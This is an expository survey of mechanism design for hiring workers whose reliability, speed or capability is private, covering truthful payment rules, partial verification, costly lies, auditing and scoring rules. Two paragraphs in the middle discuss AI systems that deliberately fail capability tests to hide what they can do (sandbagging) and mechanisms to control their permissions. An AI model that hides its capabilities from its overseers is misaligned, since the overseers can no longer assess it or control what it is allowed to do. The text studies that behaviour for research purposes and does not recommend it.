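The condition applies to the buyer too. Suppose a traveller who hates uncertainty needs a ride to the airport. A certain ride is worth 100 to her, but one that turns up with probability $p$ is worth only $100p^2$. Driver A turns up half the time and has no costs, so hiring A is worth 25. Driver B always turns up and has a cost of 60, so hiring B is worth 40. If A claims to always turn up, A gets the job, receives 60 for turning up and pays 40 for not turning up. A expects to make 10 by lying, because the payments are calculated as if a 50% chance of a ride were worth half as much as a certain ride, when it is worth only a quarter as much to the traveller.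 Zhao and colleagues leave open how to pay workers in such cases. They also point out that the condition concerns all possible types, so it may fail even if nobody in a particular auction has a reason to lie.

### Deliberate failure and honest mistakes

In the single-task auction, a worker gains nothing by taking the job and then not attempting it. Skipping the attempt saves $c$ but gives up a chance $p$ of receiving an extra $V$, and an honest worker is hired only if $pV$ is at least $c$. Worker 3 would save 60 by making no attempt, but it would owe 110 for certain instead of expecting a profit of 19.

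The payment rule makes workers report what they believe about themselves, and they bear any loss if they are wrong. If worker 1 sincerely believes that it always succeeds, it makes the same declaration as the liar and loses the same 54 on average. The buyer gains from this mistake, provided the worker can pay, because $W$ is now 129 instead of 110. If worker 3 thinks its chance of success is 0.8, it declares a net value of 108, loses to worker 2 and misses a profit of 19. Smaller errors do no harm, since any estimate above about 0.81 still wins worker 3 the same contract.

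Some people judge their abilities correctly but misjudge how willing they will be to act later. *Penalty Bidding Mechanisms for Allocating Resources and Overcoming Present Bias* (2019) studies no-show penalties for people who give too much weight to immediate costs when the time comes to turn up, and assumes they are otherwise rational.

The buyer has a strong incentive to misreport the result. If worker 3 succeeds and the buyer reports a failure, the buyer keeps work worth 210 and collects 110, for a total of 320 instead of the 110 it would get by reporting honestly. Ramchurn and colleagues argue that the buyer would rather be honest, because a false report could bankrupt a worker it wants to hire again. That argument is weak if the buyer needs the worker only once. The mechanism is much safer when both sides can observe the result or a third party can confirm it.

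### When one task depends on another

Suppose a parcel is worth 20 on arrival and can travel either by a direct route or in two stages. Firm F runs the direct route, which succeeds one time in ten, and the first stage of the other route, which succeeds half the time. Firm G runs the second stage, which also succeeds half the time. Each attempt costs 1, and G makes an attempt only if the parcel reaches it. The two-stage route has an expected net value of 0.25 × 20 − 1 − 0.5 = 3.5, compared with 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1 for the direct route.

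For such problems, Porter and colleagues let each worker's payment depend on the results of all the tasks. Without G, the buyer would use the direct route, so $W$ for G is 1. If the parcel arrives, G receives the value of 20, minus F's cost of 1, minus $W$, which comes to 18. Otherwise G pays 2. After allowing for its own cost, G expects

$$0.25 \times 17 + 0.25 \times (-3) + 0.5 \times (-2) = 2.5.$$

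If F declares a probability of one half but its first stage never succeeds, an honest G loses 2 every time. If G instead declared that it always fails, the parcel would take the direct route and G would expect to break even. Honesty is therefore no longer a dominant strategy for G, although it is still G's best choice if F is honest.

This is why Porter and colleagues settle for an ex post equilibrium when tasks depend on one another. No efficient mechanism that workers are willing to join can do better. Suppose G can also deliver directly, and its costs are such that it prefers to run the second stage if F is reliable and to deliver directly if F is not. The buyer knows only what F declared, so for the same declaration by F, G's best report changes with F's true reliability. G therefore has no single report that is always best. Porter and colleagues also show that when the tasks' values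 simply add up, dependence between tasks makes it impossible for a mechanism to be DSIC and efficient while protecting both the workers and the buyer from expected losses.

The parcel buyer loses money even if everyone is honest. The parcel can't arrive without F, so F keeps the whole net value of 3.5. G keeps the 2.5 it adds. Together they expect to make 6 from a delivery with a net value of 3.5, and the buyer has to cover the other 2.5.

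Deliberate failure is also harder to rule out here, because a worker who fails at an early task can avoid the cost of later tasks that depend on it. Porter and colleagues do not know how to extend their result to this case.

### When others have opinions about a worker's reliability

A worker can misjudge its own work. In *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, a film company keeps hiring a contractor that honestly believes its images are good enough for a feature film, but the company disagrees. The company therefore asks every contractor for an opinion on every other and combines the answers, usually as a weighted average, into a single probability of success, called trust.

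These opinions create a new reason to lie. Take two workers with no costs and a task worth 1, and give both opinions equal weight:

| | Probability that worker 1 succeeds | Probability that worker 2 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1's opinion | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Worker 2's opinion | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Worker 2 should get the job. Suppose the buyer uses Porter's payment rule but ignores the winner's opinions when calculating $W$. If worker 1 says that worker 2 always fails, worker 2's average drops to 0.3 and worker 1 gets the job. Without worker 1's opinions, the only opinion left about worker 2 is worker 2's own, which is 0.6, so $W$ is 0.6. Worker 1 expects to earn 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, whereas it would have earned nothing by being honest.

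Ramchurn and colleagues remove this incentive by making every worker's payment depend on the result, including the losers'. The winner receives $V - B$ if it succeeds and pays $B$ if it fails. A losing worker receives the same, minus the winner's declared cost. $B$ can differ between workers but must not depend on the worker's own reports. Each worker's expected profit is then the total value created minus a constant, so a worker that knows of a better candidate gains by saying so.

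If all opinions lie between 0.6 and 0.8, the buyer can set $B$ at 0.6. Each worker then receives 0.4 after a success and pays 0.6 after a failure, even one it had no part in. Both are still willing to join because the chance of success is never below 0.6. If the chance is 0.8, the workers expect a total of 0.4, which leaves the buyer with 0.4.

A single pessimistic opinion can make this much more expensive. If opinions can be as low as 0.3, the buyer must lower $B$ to 0.3 to be sure that everyone will join. At a success rate of 0.8, the two workers then expect 1.0 in total for a task with an expected value of 0.8. The buyer can pay less by basing each worker's $B$ on the other workers' reports. It calculates $B$ as the best value available without that worker, assuming that worker's opinions are the most damaging possible. For the workers in the table, $B$ is 0.45 for each, and expected payments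 total 0.7.

This method has a weaker guarantee than Porter's single-task auction. Honesty is dominant only if each worker takes the others' opinions at face value when estimating the chance of success. Otherwise, honesty is an ex post equilibrium. Ramchurn and colleagues say the buyer may combine the opinions with any formula, while Zhao and colleagues state, without giving the proof, that the formula must be linear in each opinion separately, as a weighted average or a product is. This restriction seems unnecessary if the combined figure is the true chance of success, because each worker's expected payoff is then the total value minus a constant under any formula.

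Computing time also becomes a problem in larger markets. With 20 buyers and 15 workers, the slowest runs took 34 seconds for 5 tasks, 40 minutes for 8 and three days for 10.

### Paying after the buyer sees how long the work took

When a worker's type is its speed, the buyer can learn from the result how long the work took as well as whether it succeeded. Nisan and Ronen return to the problem of finishing a set of tasks as early as possible, where each machine has a separate private time for each task. Payments based on reports alone cannot guarantee the shortest schedule, but a buyer that can observe how long each task took and pay afterwards can always get it.

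The compensation-and-bonus mechanism calculates the best schedule from the times the machines declare. After the machines do the work, it pays each one a compensation and a bonus. The compensation equals the time the machine actually spent, which cancels its cost. The bonus is minus the finishing time of the whole schedule, calculated from that machine's actual times and the other machines' declared times.

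A machine's profit is therefore its bonus, which is larger the earlier the calculated finishing time. If the machine declares its true times, the buyer chooses the schedule that makes this time as early as possible. Working below full speed can only make it later. This holds even if the other machines misreport their times or work slowly, because the formula uses their declared times, not their actual ones. Reporting honestly and working at full speed is therefore a dominant strategy, unlike in the parcel example.

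Suppose machine A needs 10, 30 and 45 minutes for three tasks, and machine B needs 100, 60 and 100. The best schedule gives A the first and third tasks and B the second, and finishes after 60 minutes. Here is what happens to A's bonus when it deviates:

| What A does | Tasks A gets | Time A spends | A's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| reports honestly and works at full speed | first and third | 55 | −60 |
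| claims that the third task takes 200 | first and second | 40 | −100 |
| claims that the second task takes 4 | all three | 85 | −85 |
| reports honestly but works slowly | first and third | 100 | −100 |

Machine A is compensated for all 100 minutes, but the payment for the extra 45 only covers its cost, and it loses 40 in bonus. No one needs to prove that A could have worked faster. A could take 60 minutes instead of 55 without losing any bonus, since this would not delay the schedule. But taking 60 minutes would reduce its bonus if B had declared 50 minutes for the second task, so full speed is the only choice that is always best for A.

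A's bonus is negative, so A would do better not to take part. The buyer can fix this by adding to each machine's bonus the time the other machines would need to finish without it, which doesn't depend on that machine's report. B alone would take 260 minutes, so A's bonus becomes 200. A alone would take 85, so B's becomes 25. The buyer then pays 340 in total for 115 minutes of work. Nisan and Ronen show that the buyer can make these bonuses as small as it likes without changing the incentives, as long as each bonus still rises with the machine's contribution.

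The mechanism needs the best schedule, which may take too long to compute. If the buyer uses an algorithm that only gets close, a machine may gain by lying to steer the algorithm towards a better schedule, for instance by claiming that the tasks it should not get would take it an extremely long time. When the number of machines is fixed and the buyer knows upper and lower limits on the times, Nisan and Ronen give a fast mechanism that comes as close to the shortest schedule as the buyer wants. Their mechanism rounds the times before calculating the schedule and the bonus, but compensates each machine for its exact time.

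Porter and colleagues apply the same idea to work that can fail, assuming the buyer learns each worker's actual cost afterwards. The buyer reimburses that cost and adds a small share of the difference between the value created and the value available without the worker. In the three-worker example, a share of one tenth means worker 3 gains 4 if it succeeds and loses 17 if it fails, instead of 40 and 170. Its expected gain falls from 19 to 1.9, and the buyer's rises from 110 to 127.1.

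Smaller stakes make the fines easier to bear but also reduce the penalty for lying. Worker 1 now expects to lose only 5.4 by claiming to be certain of success, so it would still lie if having the job on its record were worth 6. The buyer must also observe the true cost and not just an invoice, because a worker that adds 10 in invented expenses receives 10 more in reimbursement and loses only 1 in bonus.

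## When a worker cannot tell every lie

A machine can work more slowly than it is able to, but not faster. A buyer that can watch machines work may therefore face only one kind of lie, in which a fast machine passes for a slow one. Economists use the term partial verification when a worker's true type limits which types it can report. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) worked out when the revelation principle still holds under such limits.

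A graph can show which lies each worker can tell. Each type is a point, and an arrow from one type to another means that a worker of the first type can pass for the second. For machines of three speeds, arrows run from fast to medium, from fast to slow and from medium to slow, but not the other way. In an ordinary auction, arrows join every pair of types in both directions.

For each missing arrow, the buyer has one fewer lie to deter. The earlier rule assigned 4 units to a worker reporting a cost of 1 per unit and 6 units to one reporting a cost of 2, and no payments could make it truthful when workers could report either cost. Suppose now that cost depends on speed, and that the slower worker, whose cost is 2, cannot pass for the faster one. The buyer pays 10 for the 4 units and 12 for the 6. The faster worker then earns 6 whichever cost it reports, and the slower one breaks even. The slower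 worker would earn 2 by reporting a cost of 1, but it cannot do so. The rule is therefore truthful, even though it gives more work to the worker with the higher cost.

A buyer that can catch only large lies gets no such benefit. Suppose that workers can misstate their costs by at most 0.01 in either direction. The argument that a worker's load cannot rise with its reported cost still applies to any two costs within 0.01 of each other, and if the load cannot rise over any small step, it cannot rise over a large one. Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues state the general result in *Mechanism Design*. If every type between two possible types is also possible, limiting the size of lies does not expand what truthful mechanisms can achieve, however tight the limit.

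### The nested range condition

In the usual proof of the revelation principle, a worker gains nothing by lying to the new, direct mechanism because, under the old rules, it could have sent the message that the mechanism now sends on its behalf. This argument can fail under partial verification, since the worker may not have been able to send that message itself.

Suppose workers of type B did best under the old rules by reporting C. In the new mechanism, anyone who reports B gets the outcome that reporting C used to give. If a worker of type A can report B but not C, it can now get that outcome, which it could not get before.

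Green and Laffont's nested range condition rules this out. If A can report B, and B can report C, then A can report C. Writing $M(t)$ for the set of types that a worker of type $t$ can report, the condition is

$$t' \in M(t) \;\Rightarrow\; M(t') \subseteq M(t).$$

If type $t'$ sent the message $s(t')$ under the old rules, that message belongs to $M(t')$ and therefore to $M(t)$. A worker of type $t$ could also have sent it, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Without payments, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

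One-sided pretence satisfies the condition. If a machine of speed 8 can pass for one of speed 5, and a machine of speed 5 can pass for one of speed 3, then the machine of speed 8 can also pass for one of speed 3 by slowing down further. Withholding evidence satisfies the condition too. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021) consider college applicants who can take two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, and hide one of the scores. A college that accepts applicants with only a high ACT score must also accept applicants with the same ACT score and a low SAT score, because they would otherwise hide the SAT score. A provider that can choose which of its benchmark results to show a buyer is in the same position.

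Researchers disagree about how often Green and Laffont's condition holds. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, derive the possible reports from the documents each participant has. An equivalent condition holds if everyone is free to present all their documents together, which Bull and Watson argue is common in practice. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suggest that Green and Laffont's condition may be too restrictive.

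Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the condition to AI systems that may hide what they can do. They assume that a system can hide a capability but not fake one, so it can fail a test on purpose but cannot pass one that is beyond its abilities. The system also chooses an action after it reports. A direct mechanism must therefore make it optimal for the system both to report honestly and to follow the recommended action. Otherwise, a system could claim to be weak and then use its full abilities.

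*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, revised in October 2026, extends the result to relationships in which the system's type and permissions change over time. A direct mechanism with honest reports and obedient actions can reproduce any equilibrium outcome if the nested range condition holds, every type can report itself, and a system that can pass for another can also take every action and send every message available to the other. Honesty is then an equilibrium but may not be the only one, as with the ordinary principle.

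Even when the principle holds, asking a system to report its type may be useless. In one example, Bergemann and colleagues let the designer test a system before deciding what to permit. The designer can do as well as if it knew each system's type when more capable systems have preferences closer to its own, but when their preferences are further from its own, the designer can do no better than to give every system the same permissions.

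### When the middle worker has to exaggerate

The nested range condition fails when workers can exaggerate a little but not a lot. Caragiannis and colleagues give an example with three types, which can stand for skill levels. Each worker can claim its own level or the next one up. The buyer wants to hire only workers of levels 2 and 3. Being hired is worth 1 to every worker, and the buyer cannot use payments to influence what they report.

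| True level | Levels it can claim | If the buyer hires anyone claiming 2 or 3 | If the buyer hires only those claiming 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | claims 2 and gets the job | cannot claim 3, so does not get the job |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | gets the job | claims 3 and gets the job |
| 3 | 3 | gets the job | gets the job |

If the buyer hires workers who report level 2, it also hires level-1 workers, because they can make the same report. To keep them out, it must turn down everyone who reports level 2. Level-2 workers then have to claim level 3 to get the job, which level-1 workers cannot do. The buyer therefore hires exactly the workers it wanted, which no truthful rule can achieve. But a level-2 worker who refuses to exaggerate, or doesn't realise that it should, loses the job.

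Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, restores the revelation principle by separating what a worker says from the evidence it shows. Workers can claim any level, and the buyer then specifies what evidence each must produce. A level 2 worker that would previously have passed for level 3 can now admit its true level and get the job by producing the same evidence as before. Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, objects that this helps little in designing a mechanism, because the buyer still has to work out what evidence to ask of each type.

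### What payments change

In the three-level example, a buyer can get honest reports by paying 1 to anyone who admits to being level 1. A level-1 worker then does as well by admitting its level as by getting the job. If the buyer cannot charge workers, this is the cheapest truthful rule, but it means paying every unskilled worker who applies. Hiring only those who claim level 3 costs nothing extra. A buyer that can charge workers could instead collect 1 from everyone it hires. Level-1 workers would then have no reason to lie, but skilled workers would also gain nothing from the job.

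Payments cannot always make workers report honestly. Suppose now that workers can also understate their level, and that doing the job costs a level-1 worker 30 and the others 40. The buyer still wants to hire only levels 2 and 3. Let $d$ be the extra pay for reporting level 2 instead of level 1. A level-2 worker will report honestly only if $d$ is at least 40, because a worker who reports level 1 avoids the work. A level-1 worker will report honestly only if $d$ is at most 30, so no payments can make both report honestly.

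The buyer can still hire the right workers by offering the job, with a payment of 45, to anyone who can pass for level 3, and nothing to anyone else. Level-2 workers exaggerate their level and make a profit of 5, and level-1 workers cannot get the job.

If level-2 workers could not understate their level, the buyer could get honest reports by also paying 15 to anyone who reports being level 1. A level-1 worker would then earn 15 whether or not it lied. But a level-2 worker that can pass for level 1 would rather take the 15 than earn 5 by doing the job.

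Kephart explains that when the buyer pays one type more for being honest, other types that can pass for it become tempted to do so. The buyer must then pay them more for being honest too, and so on backwards along the arrows. This works unless the chain reaches the type that the original worker was tempted to imitate, because paying that type more would strengthen the original temptation.

With payments, therefore, only loops in the graph matter. *Mechanism design with partial verification and revelation principle* (Yu, 2011) gives the exact condition, called strong decomposability, which requires that any two types that can reach each other by following arrows can report the same set of types. The original three-level example has no loops between different types, so it meets this condition even though it fails the nested range condition. Once workers can also understate their level, levels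 1 and 2 can pass for each other, but only level 2 can pass for level 3, so strong decomposability fails.

Yu was correcting an earlier claim by Vincenzo Auletta, Paolo Penna and colleagues that, with payments, the principle holds exactly when a reduced version of the graph satisfies the nested range condition. Auletta, Penna and colleagues (2011) accepted the correction in *A response to "Mechanism Design with Partial Verification and Revelation Principle"*, but added that it did not affect their separate result about how hard it is to find mechanisms that rely on misreporting.

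### When lies are possible but costly

Often a worker can lie, but only by spending money or effort. *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2015) models this by assigning a cost to each false report. Partial verification is the special case in which every lie has either zero or infinite cost.

Making misreporting costly can save the buyer money. In the earlier example with loads of 4 and 6, the faster worker earned 6 because it could pretend to be slow and be paid 12 for six units that truly cost it 6. Suppose that, to be believed, it must keep its machine running for as long as the slower worker would. The six units then cost it 12, and the lie earns it nothing. The buyer can now pay it 4 instead of 10 for the four units it does when it reports truthfully.

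Kephart gives an example in which a buyer inspects a crate of produce that may be fresh, decent or rotten. The seller gains 20 if the buyer accepts the crate, and can use dyes and scents to make the produce look one grade better for 10 or two grades better for 30. The buyer wants to accept only fresh and decent crates. If the buyer accepts everything that looks at least decent, a seller with a rotten crate will spend 10 to gain 20. If the buyer accepts only crates that look fresh, a seller with a decent crate will spend 10 to make it look fresh, but a seller with a rotten crate will not, because the disguise would cost 30, more than the seller would gain.

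As in the skill example, the buyer gets what it wants because the middle type misreports, but here the seller wastes 10 on dye. If the buyer can change the price, it can accept decent-looking crates and pay 10 less. The seller of a decent crate still gains 10 without using dye, and the seller of a rotten crate would only break even by making it look decent. The buyer saves the 10 that the seller would have spent on dye.

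For costly lies with payments, Kephart proves a generalisation of Yu's condition. Let $c(A,B)$ be the cost to type A of passing for B. For all types A, B and X, either

$$c(A,X) \le c(A,B) + c(B,X),$$

or no chain of affordable lies leads from B back to A, where "affordable" means only that the cost is finite. The inequality says that a worker cannot save money by splitting a large lie into two smaller ones told by different types. The crate example violates it, because improving the appearance by two grades costs 30 and improving it by one grade twice costs 20. Lower prices solved the problem for this buyer, but with the same costs of lying and different preferences, a buyer might need some sellers to misreport.

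Without payments, the condition is much stricter. If every lie is possible at some finite cost, the revelation principle holds for all preferences only if each worker's cost is the same for every lie it could tell. That is implausible for capability, because a large exaggeration usually takes more effort than a small one.

### The difficulty of finding the best mechanism

A buyer that does not require truthful reports may save money but faces a harder design problem. In a truthful mechanism, the buyer knows what each type will report and only has to choose the payments. Caragiannis and colleagues show that a computer can find the cheapest payments quickly. If workers may misreport, the buyer must also decide which report each type should make. With 20 types and three possible reports for each, there are about 3.5 billion combinations.

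Caragiannis and colleagues prove that finding the cheapest such mechanism is NP-hard, even if there are only two outcomes, the graph has no loops and each type has at most two lies available. The problem can remain NP-hard when the buyer knows which outcome should follow each report and only needs to set the payments. However, they find a fast method for types arranged in a line, where each worker can claim only its own type or the next one and no outcome benefits the worker before payment. This covers any number of skill levels like those in the example, if the job is a cost to the worker.

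*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) shows that finding the best mechanism without payments is NP-hard when the revelation principle fails, even with two outcomes that all workers rank in the same way. If the buyer considers only truthful mechanisms and workers share the same preferences, a fast algorithm can find the best one. If their preferences differ, finding the best truthful mechanism can be NP-hard with only three outcomes, unless the buyer is willing to choose outcomes at random.

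Kephart and Conitzer find that some problems become easier when the buyer specifies more about the result. If every type must get a different outcome and a particular level of profit, a computer can quickly check whether any mechanism achieves this, even with arbitrary reporting costs. Problems with only a few types are also easy, because the computer can try every combination of reports. The hardness results therefore matter little to a buyer that sorts workers into three skill levels, but could matter to one that distinguishes hundreds of combinations of speed, memory and location.

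### Whether workers really cannot overstate capability

A slow machine can declare that it is fast. Strausz compares this to a person with $10 who can say he has $20 but cannot take $20 out of his pocket. A model in which a worker "cannot report" a higher capability therefore assumes that the worker cannot back up the claim and that the buyer will respond when the worker fails to do so. The missing arrow in the graph depends on what the buyer observes and what it can do afterwards.

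A test before hiring can prevent incapable workers from claiming to be capable if only capable workers can pass it. If a worker can borrow a faster machine for the test, the lie is still possible, but the worker bears the cost of borrowing.

If the buyer learns the truth only after the work, it has to rely on punishment. Caragiannis and colleagues show that withholding payment is enough when the work itself never benefits the worker. A liar that the buyer is certain to catch then goes unpaid, while an honest worker at least breaks even. But in the three-level example, being hired is worth 1 even without further payment. A level-1 worker that lies will already have that benefit when the buyer discovers the lie, so the buyer needs a fine of at least 1 to deter it. Under limited liability, the buyer may be unable to collect that fine. The auctions that rule out overstated capacity by assuming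 a heavy penalty for missing units also depend on punishment.

The buyer must also be able to tell from the result that the worker lied. If a worker promises to finish a job in 30 minutes but takes 60, that job alone can expose the lie, provided that nothing else could have delayed the work. Reliability is harder to check. A worker that succeeds half the time but claims a success rate of 90% may well complete its first task, and an honest worker with a 90% success rate may fail. The buyer cannot tell them apart from one result, so it would be wrong to treat the exaggerated claim as impossible. The buyer has to deal with lies that it catches only some of the time.

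## Auditing reported capability

A buyer that checks only some claims can still deter lies if it punishes the liars it catches heavily enough. Let $G$ be the worker's gain from an undetected lie, $F$ its loss from a detected one (both compared with being honest), and $q$ the probability of detection. Lying does not pay if

$$(1-q)\,G \le q\,F, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q \ge \frac{G}{G+F}.$$

If a worker gains 30 from an undetected lie and loses $F = 70$ relative to honest reporting when caught, the buyer must catch at least 30% of liars to deter lying. Raising $F$ to 270 lowers this to 10%. If a caught worker ends up no worse off than an honest one, $F$ is zero and the buyer must catch every liar.

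The buyer may not know exactly how much a worker gains by lying. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) allows for this by setting the audit rate high enough that a liar expects a loss of a chosen size, called the margin. In the example, a margin of 5 raises the rate from 30% to 35%, which keeps lying unprofitable even if the buyer has underestimated the gain by 5. The result assumes that the buyer can collect the fines and commit to the audit rate. Commitment is difficult because if everyone is honest, audits find nothing and the buyer saves money by skipping them.

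### Small chances of detection and large payments

Caragiannis and colleagues use probabilistic verification instead of fixed limits on which lies a worker can tell. A worker may report any type, but the buyer catches each lie with a probability that can depend on the true and reported types. If the buyer catches a lie after the work is done, it withholds the payment. If every lie has a positive chance of detection and payments can be as large as necessary, the buyer can make any assignment rule truthful.

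Auditing can make workers report truthfully under some rules where payments alone cannot. One such rule gives 4 units to a worker reporting a cost of 1 per unit and 6 units to one reporting a cost of 2. Suppose the buyer pays 8.8 for the 4 units and 12 for the 6, but catches one lie in ten and pays nothing to a worker it catches. A worker with a cost of 1 earns 4.8 by being honest. If it lies, it does 6 units for an average payment of 10.8, so it again earns 4.8 on average. A worker with a cost of 2 breaks even by being honest and loses 0.08 on average by lying.

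If the buyer catches only one lie in a hundred, the lowest payments that keep workers truthful are about 98.5 and 101.5, for work that costs them 4 and 12. If workers caught lying lost their payment and also paid a fine of 588, the buyer would need to pay only 4 and 12.

The general proof starts with any set of payments and adds the same bonus to all of them. A worker loses the bonus only if caught lying. If $d$ is the smallest chance of detection and $\Delta$ the largest expected gain from lying before the bonus, a bonus of $\Delta/d$ removes the gain. The buyer must pay this bonus for every report, including those that bring the worker no work.

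Caragiannis and colleagues illustrate imperfect detection with a machine that may misreport its speed. The buyer can see that the machine starts on time, and the machine cannot stop until it finishes, but the buyer can check only once whether it is still running. The buyer checks at a random moment in an interval around the declared finishing time, and detects a lie if it finds the machine stopped before the declared time or still running after it.

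Suppose a job really takes 60 minutes and the buyer checks up to 20 minutes before or after the declared time:

| Declared time | When the buyer checks | When a check exposes the lie | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 39 to 79 | 59 to 60 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 30 to 70 | 50 to 60 | 25% |
| 40 | 20 to 60 | 40 to 60 | 50% |
| 30 | 10 to 50 | 30 to 50 | 50% |
| 70 | 50 to 90 | 60 to 70 | 25% |

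The chance of detection never exceeds one half, because half of the possible checks fall on the side of the declared time where the machine behaves as claimed. The chance approaches zero as the lie gets smaller. The theorem therefore applies if machines come in a limited number of speeds, but not if their speeds can be arbitrarily close together, because no single bonus is then sure to deter every lie.

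### What changes when fines are bounded

A buyer may be unable to pay large bonuses or collect large fines. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a principal who pays a fixed amount for each report and takes a fixed penalty from anyone it catches lying. To deter a worker that would earn $u$ by being honest, the buyer must audit a report with probability

$$\frac{\text{payment for the report} - u}{\text{penalty}}.$$

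If $u$ is zero and the penalty is ten times the payment, auditing 10% of reports is enough. If the buyer can only take back the payment, it must audit all of them.

All workers who make the same false report expect to earn the same amount, so those who would earn least from honesty have the most to gain from lying. Das and colleagues show that workers below a threshold lie and those above it report truthfully. Because the lowest types are the hardest to deter, a buyer whose audits are expensive may do better to let some of them lie.

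The buyer can instead make honesty more attractive to the least capable workers by paying them more than their capability is worth. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) finds the best compromise between this overpayment and the number of audits. Its example is a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can call some of them in to retake it. In procurement terms, each worker has a capability $t$ between 0 and 1, and the buyer wants to pay each one exactly $t$.

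Meir and colleagues require that honesty be a dominant strategy, that an honest worker never receive less than $t$, and that no worker ever pay more than a maximum fine $x$. Their mechanism has a cutoff $g$. A worker that reports $g$ or less receives $g$ without an audit. The buyer audits a higher report $r$ with probability

$$q(r) = \frac{r-g}{r+x}$$

and pays $r$ unless the audit exposes a lie, in which case the worker pays $x$.

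A liar that reports $r$ above the cutoff expects

$$[1-q(r)]\,r - q(r)\,x = r - q(r)\,(r+x) = r-(r-g) = g.$$

A worker who makes a false report at or below the cutoff also receives $g$. An honest worker receives the larger of $t$ and $g$, so no worker can gain by lying.

For example, let the cutoff be 0.5 and suppose there are no fines beyond withholding the payment, so $x = 0$. The buyer audits a report of 0.8 with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. A liar that reports 0.8 receives it with probability 0.625 and otherwise gets nothing, so it expects 0.5. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of workers the buyer audits is

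$$\int_{0.5}^1 \frac{t-0.5}{t}\,dt = 0.5 - 0.5\ln 2 \approx 0.153,$$

and the average overpayment is

$$\int_0^{0.5}(0.5-t)\,dt = 0.125.$$

A higher cutoff reduces auditing but increases overpayment, while a larger fine reduces auditing at no cost in overpayment:

| Cutoff | Average overpayment | Share audited with no fine | Share audited with a fine of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 31% |
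| 0.25 | 0.031 | 40% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 15% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 3% | 2% |

The best cutoff depends on how much an audit costs. If there is no fine and each audit costs 0.1, the total of overpayment and audit costs is lowest at a cutoff of about 0.17, where the buyer audits about half the workers.

Meir and colleagues prove that, for any mechanism meeting their three requirements, some cutoff requires no more audits and causes no more overpayment, on average or at worst, whatever the distribution of capabilities. To see why, let $g$ be the most that a liar can expect to receive under that mechanism once it imposes the maximum fine. Every honest worker must receive at least $g$, so overpayment is at least as high as with a cutoff of $g$. An unaudited worker that reports $r$ must receive at least $r$, because it might be honest. The buyer must therefore audit that report with probability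 at least $(r-g)/(r+x)$ to keep a liar's expected payment down to $g$.

Without fines, the buyer must either overpay or audit every worker if some workers have zero capability. Real distributions are often more favourable than the uniform one. If scores are distributed as they are on the SAT, a US college admission test, auditing 20% of students keeps the average overpayment below 5% of the grade even without fines.

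The buyer needs to know the distribution only to choose the cutoff, not to keep workers honest. It can set each worker's cutoff from the other workers' reports, so no worker can influence its own cutoff. With $n$ workers, this adds at most $1/n$ to the average overpayment and requires no extra audits.

Workers below the cutoff expect $g$ whether they lie or tell the truth, so the mechanism relies on indifferent workers to be honest. Das and colleagues instead assume that workers settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal. A buyer worried about this could audit reports above the cutoff slightly more often.

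### Tests that make mistakes

The cutoff mechanism assumes that an audit reveals the worker's exact capability. Suppose the buyer audits a worker with ten trial tasks and treats any score other than the reported rate as a lie. A worker that truthfully reports an 80% success rate completes exactly eight tasks only 30% of the time, so the buyer would wrongly treat it as a liar in 70% of audits.

The buyer could set a pass mark instead. If the pass mark is eight, the honest worker fails 32% of the time, while a worker with a true success rate of 50% passes 5% of the time. Lowering the pass mark to six cuts the honest worker's failure rate to 3%, but the weaker worker then passes 38% of the time.

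A proper scoring rule avoids having to decide whether a particular worker lied. It is a payment formula under which a worker earns the most on average by reporting its true expected result. If a worker reports $r$ and its measured result is $s$, one such formula pays $2rs - r^2$. A worker whose results average $t$ then expects

$$2rt-r^2 = t^2-(r-t)^2,$$

which is highest when $r=t$. Unlike a payment for success on the job itself, the scoring rule can use a separate test.

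Applying this formula only to audited workers, while paying the others what they report, would give workers a reason to exaggerate and hope to avoid an audit. Meir and colleagues correct for this by choosing the audit rate and both payments together. In their simplest mechanism, the buyer audits a report $r$ with probability $r$, pays $2s - \tfrac34$ after an audit and pays $r + \tfrac14$ otherwise. The worker's average payment is

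$$r\left(2t-\tfrac34\right)+(1-r)\left(r+\tfrac14\right)=\tfrac14+2rt-r^2,$$

so it does best by reporting $t$. The honest worker expects $t^2+\tfrac14$, which is never less than $t$, but an unlucky result can still leave it with a fine of up to 0.75.

Noisy tests require many more audits. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, this mechanism audits half the workers and overpays by 1/12 on average. If tests were perfect, a cutoff mechanism with the same maximum fine and average overpayment would audit only about 11% of workers. Meir and colleagues can make the overpayment as small as they like with other scoring rules, but this requires more audits or larger fines. They conjecture that without fines, a buyer can do no better than to choose at random between auditing everyone and paying everyone the maximum.

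The scoring rule also penalizes small lies only lightly. A worker with a capability of 0.8 that reports 0.9 loses 0.01 on average, so it would still exaggerate if the higher report helped it win other work.

### Choosing the test to fit the report

In the examples so far, the buyer has only one kind of test. In *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2025) let the buyer choose a pass-fail test after hearing the report. A worker that claims to be fast might have to complete a timed job, while one that claims to have a lot of memory might have to load a large file.

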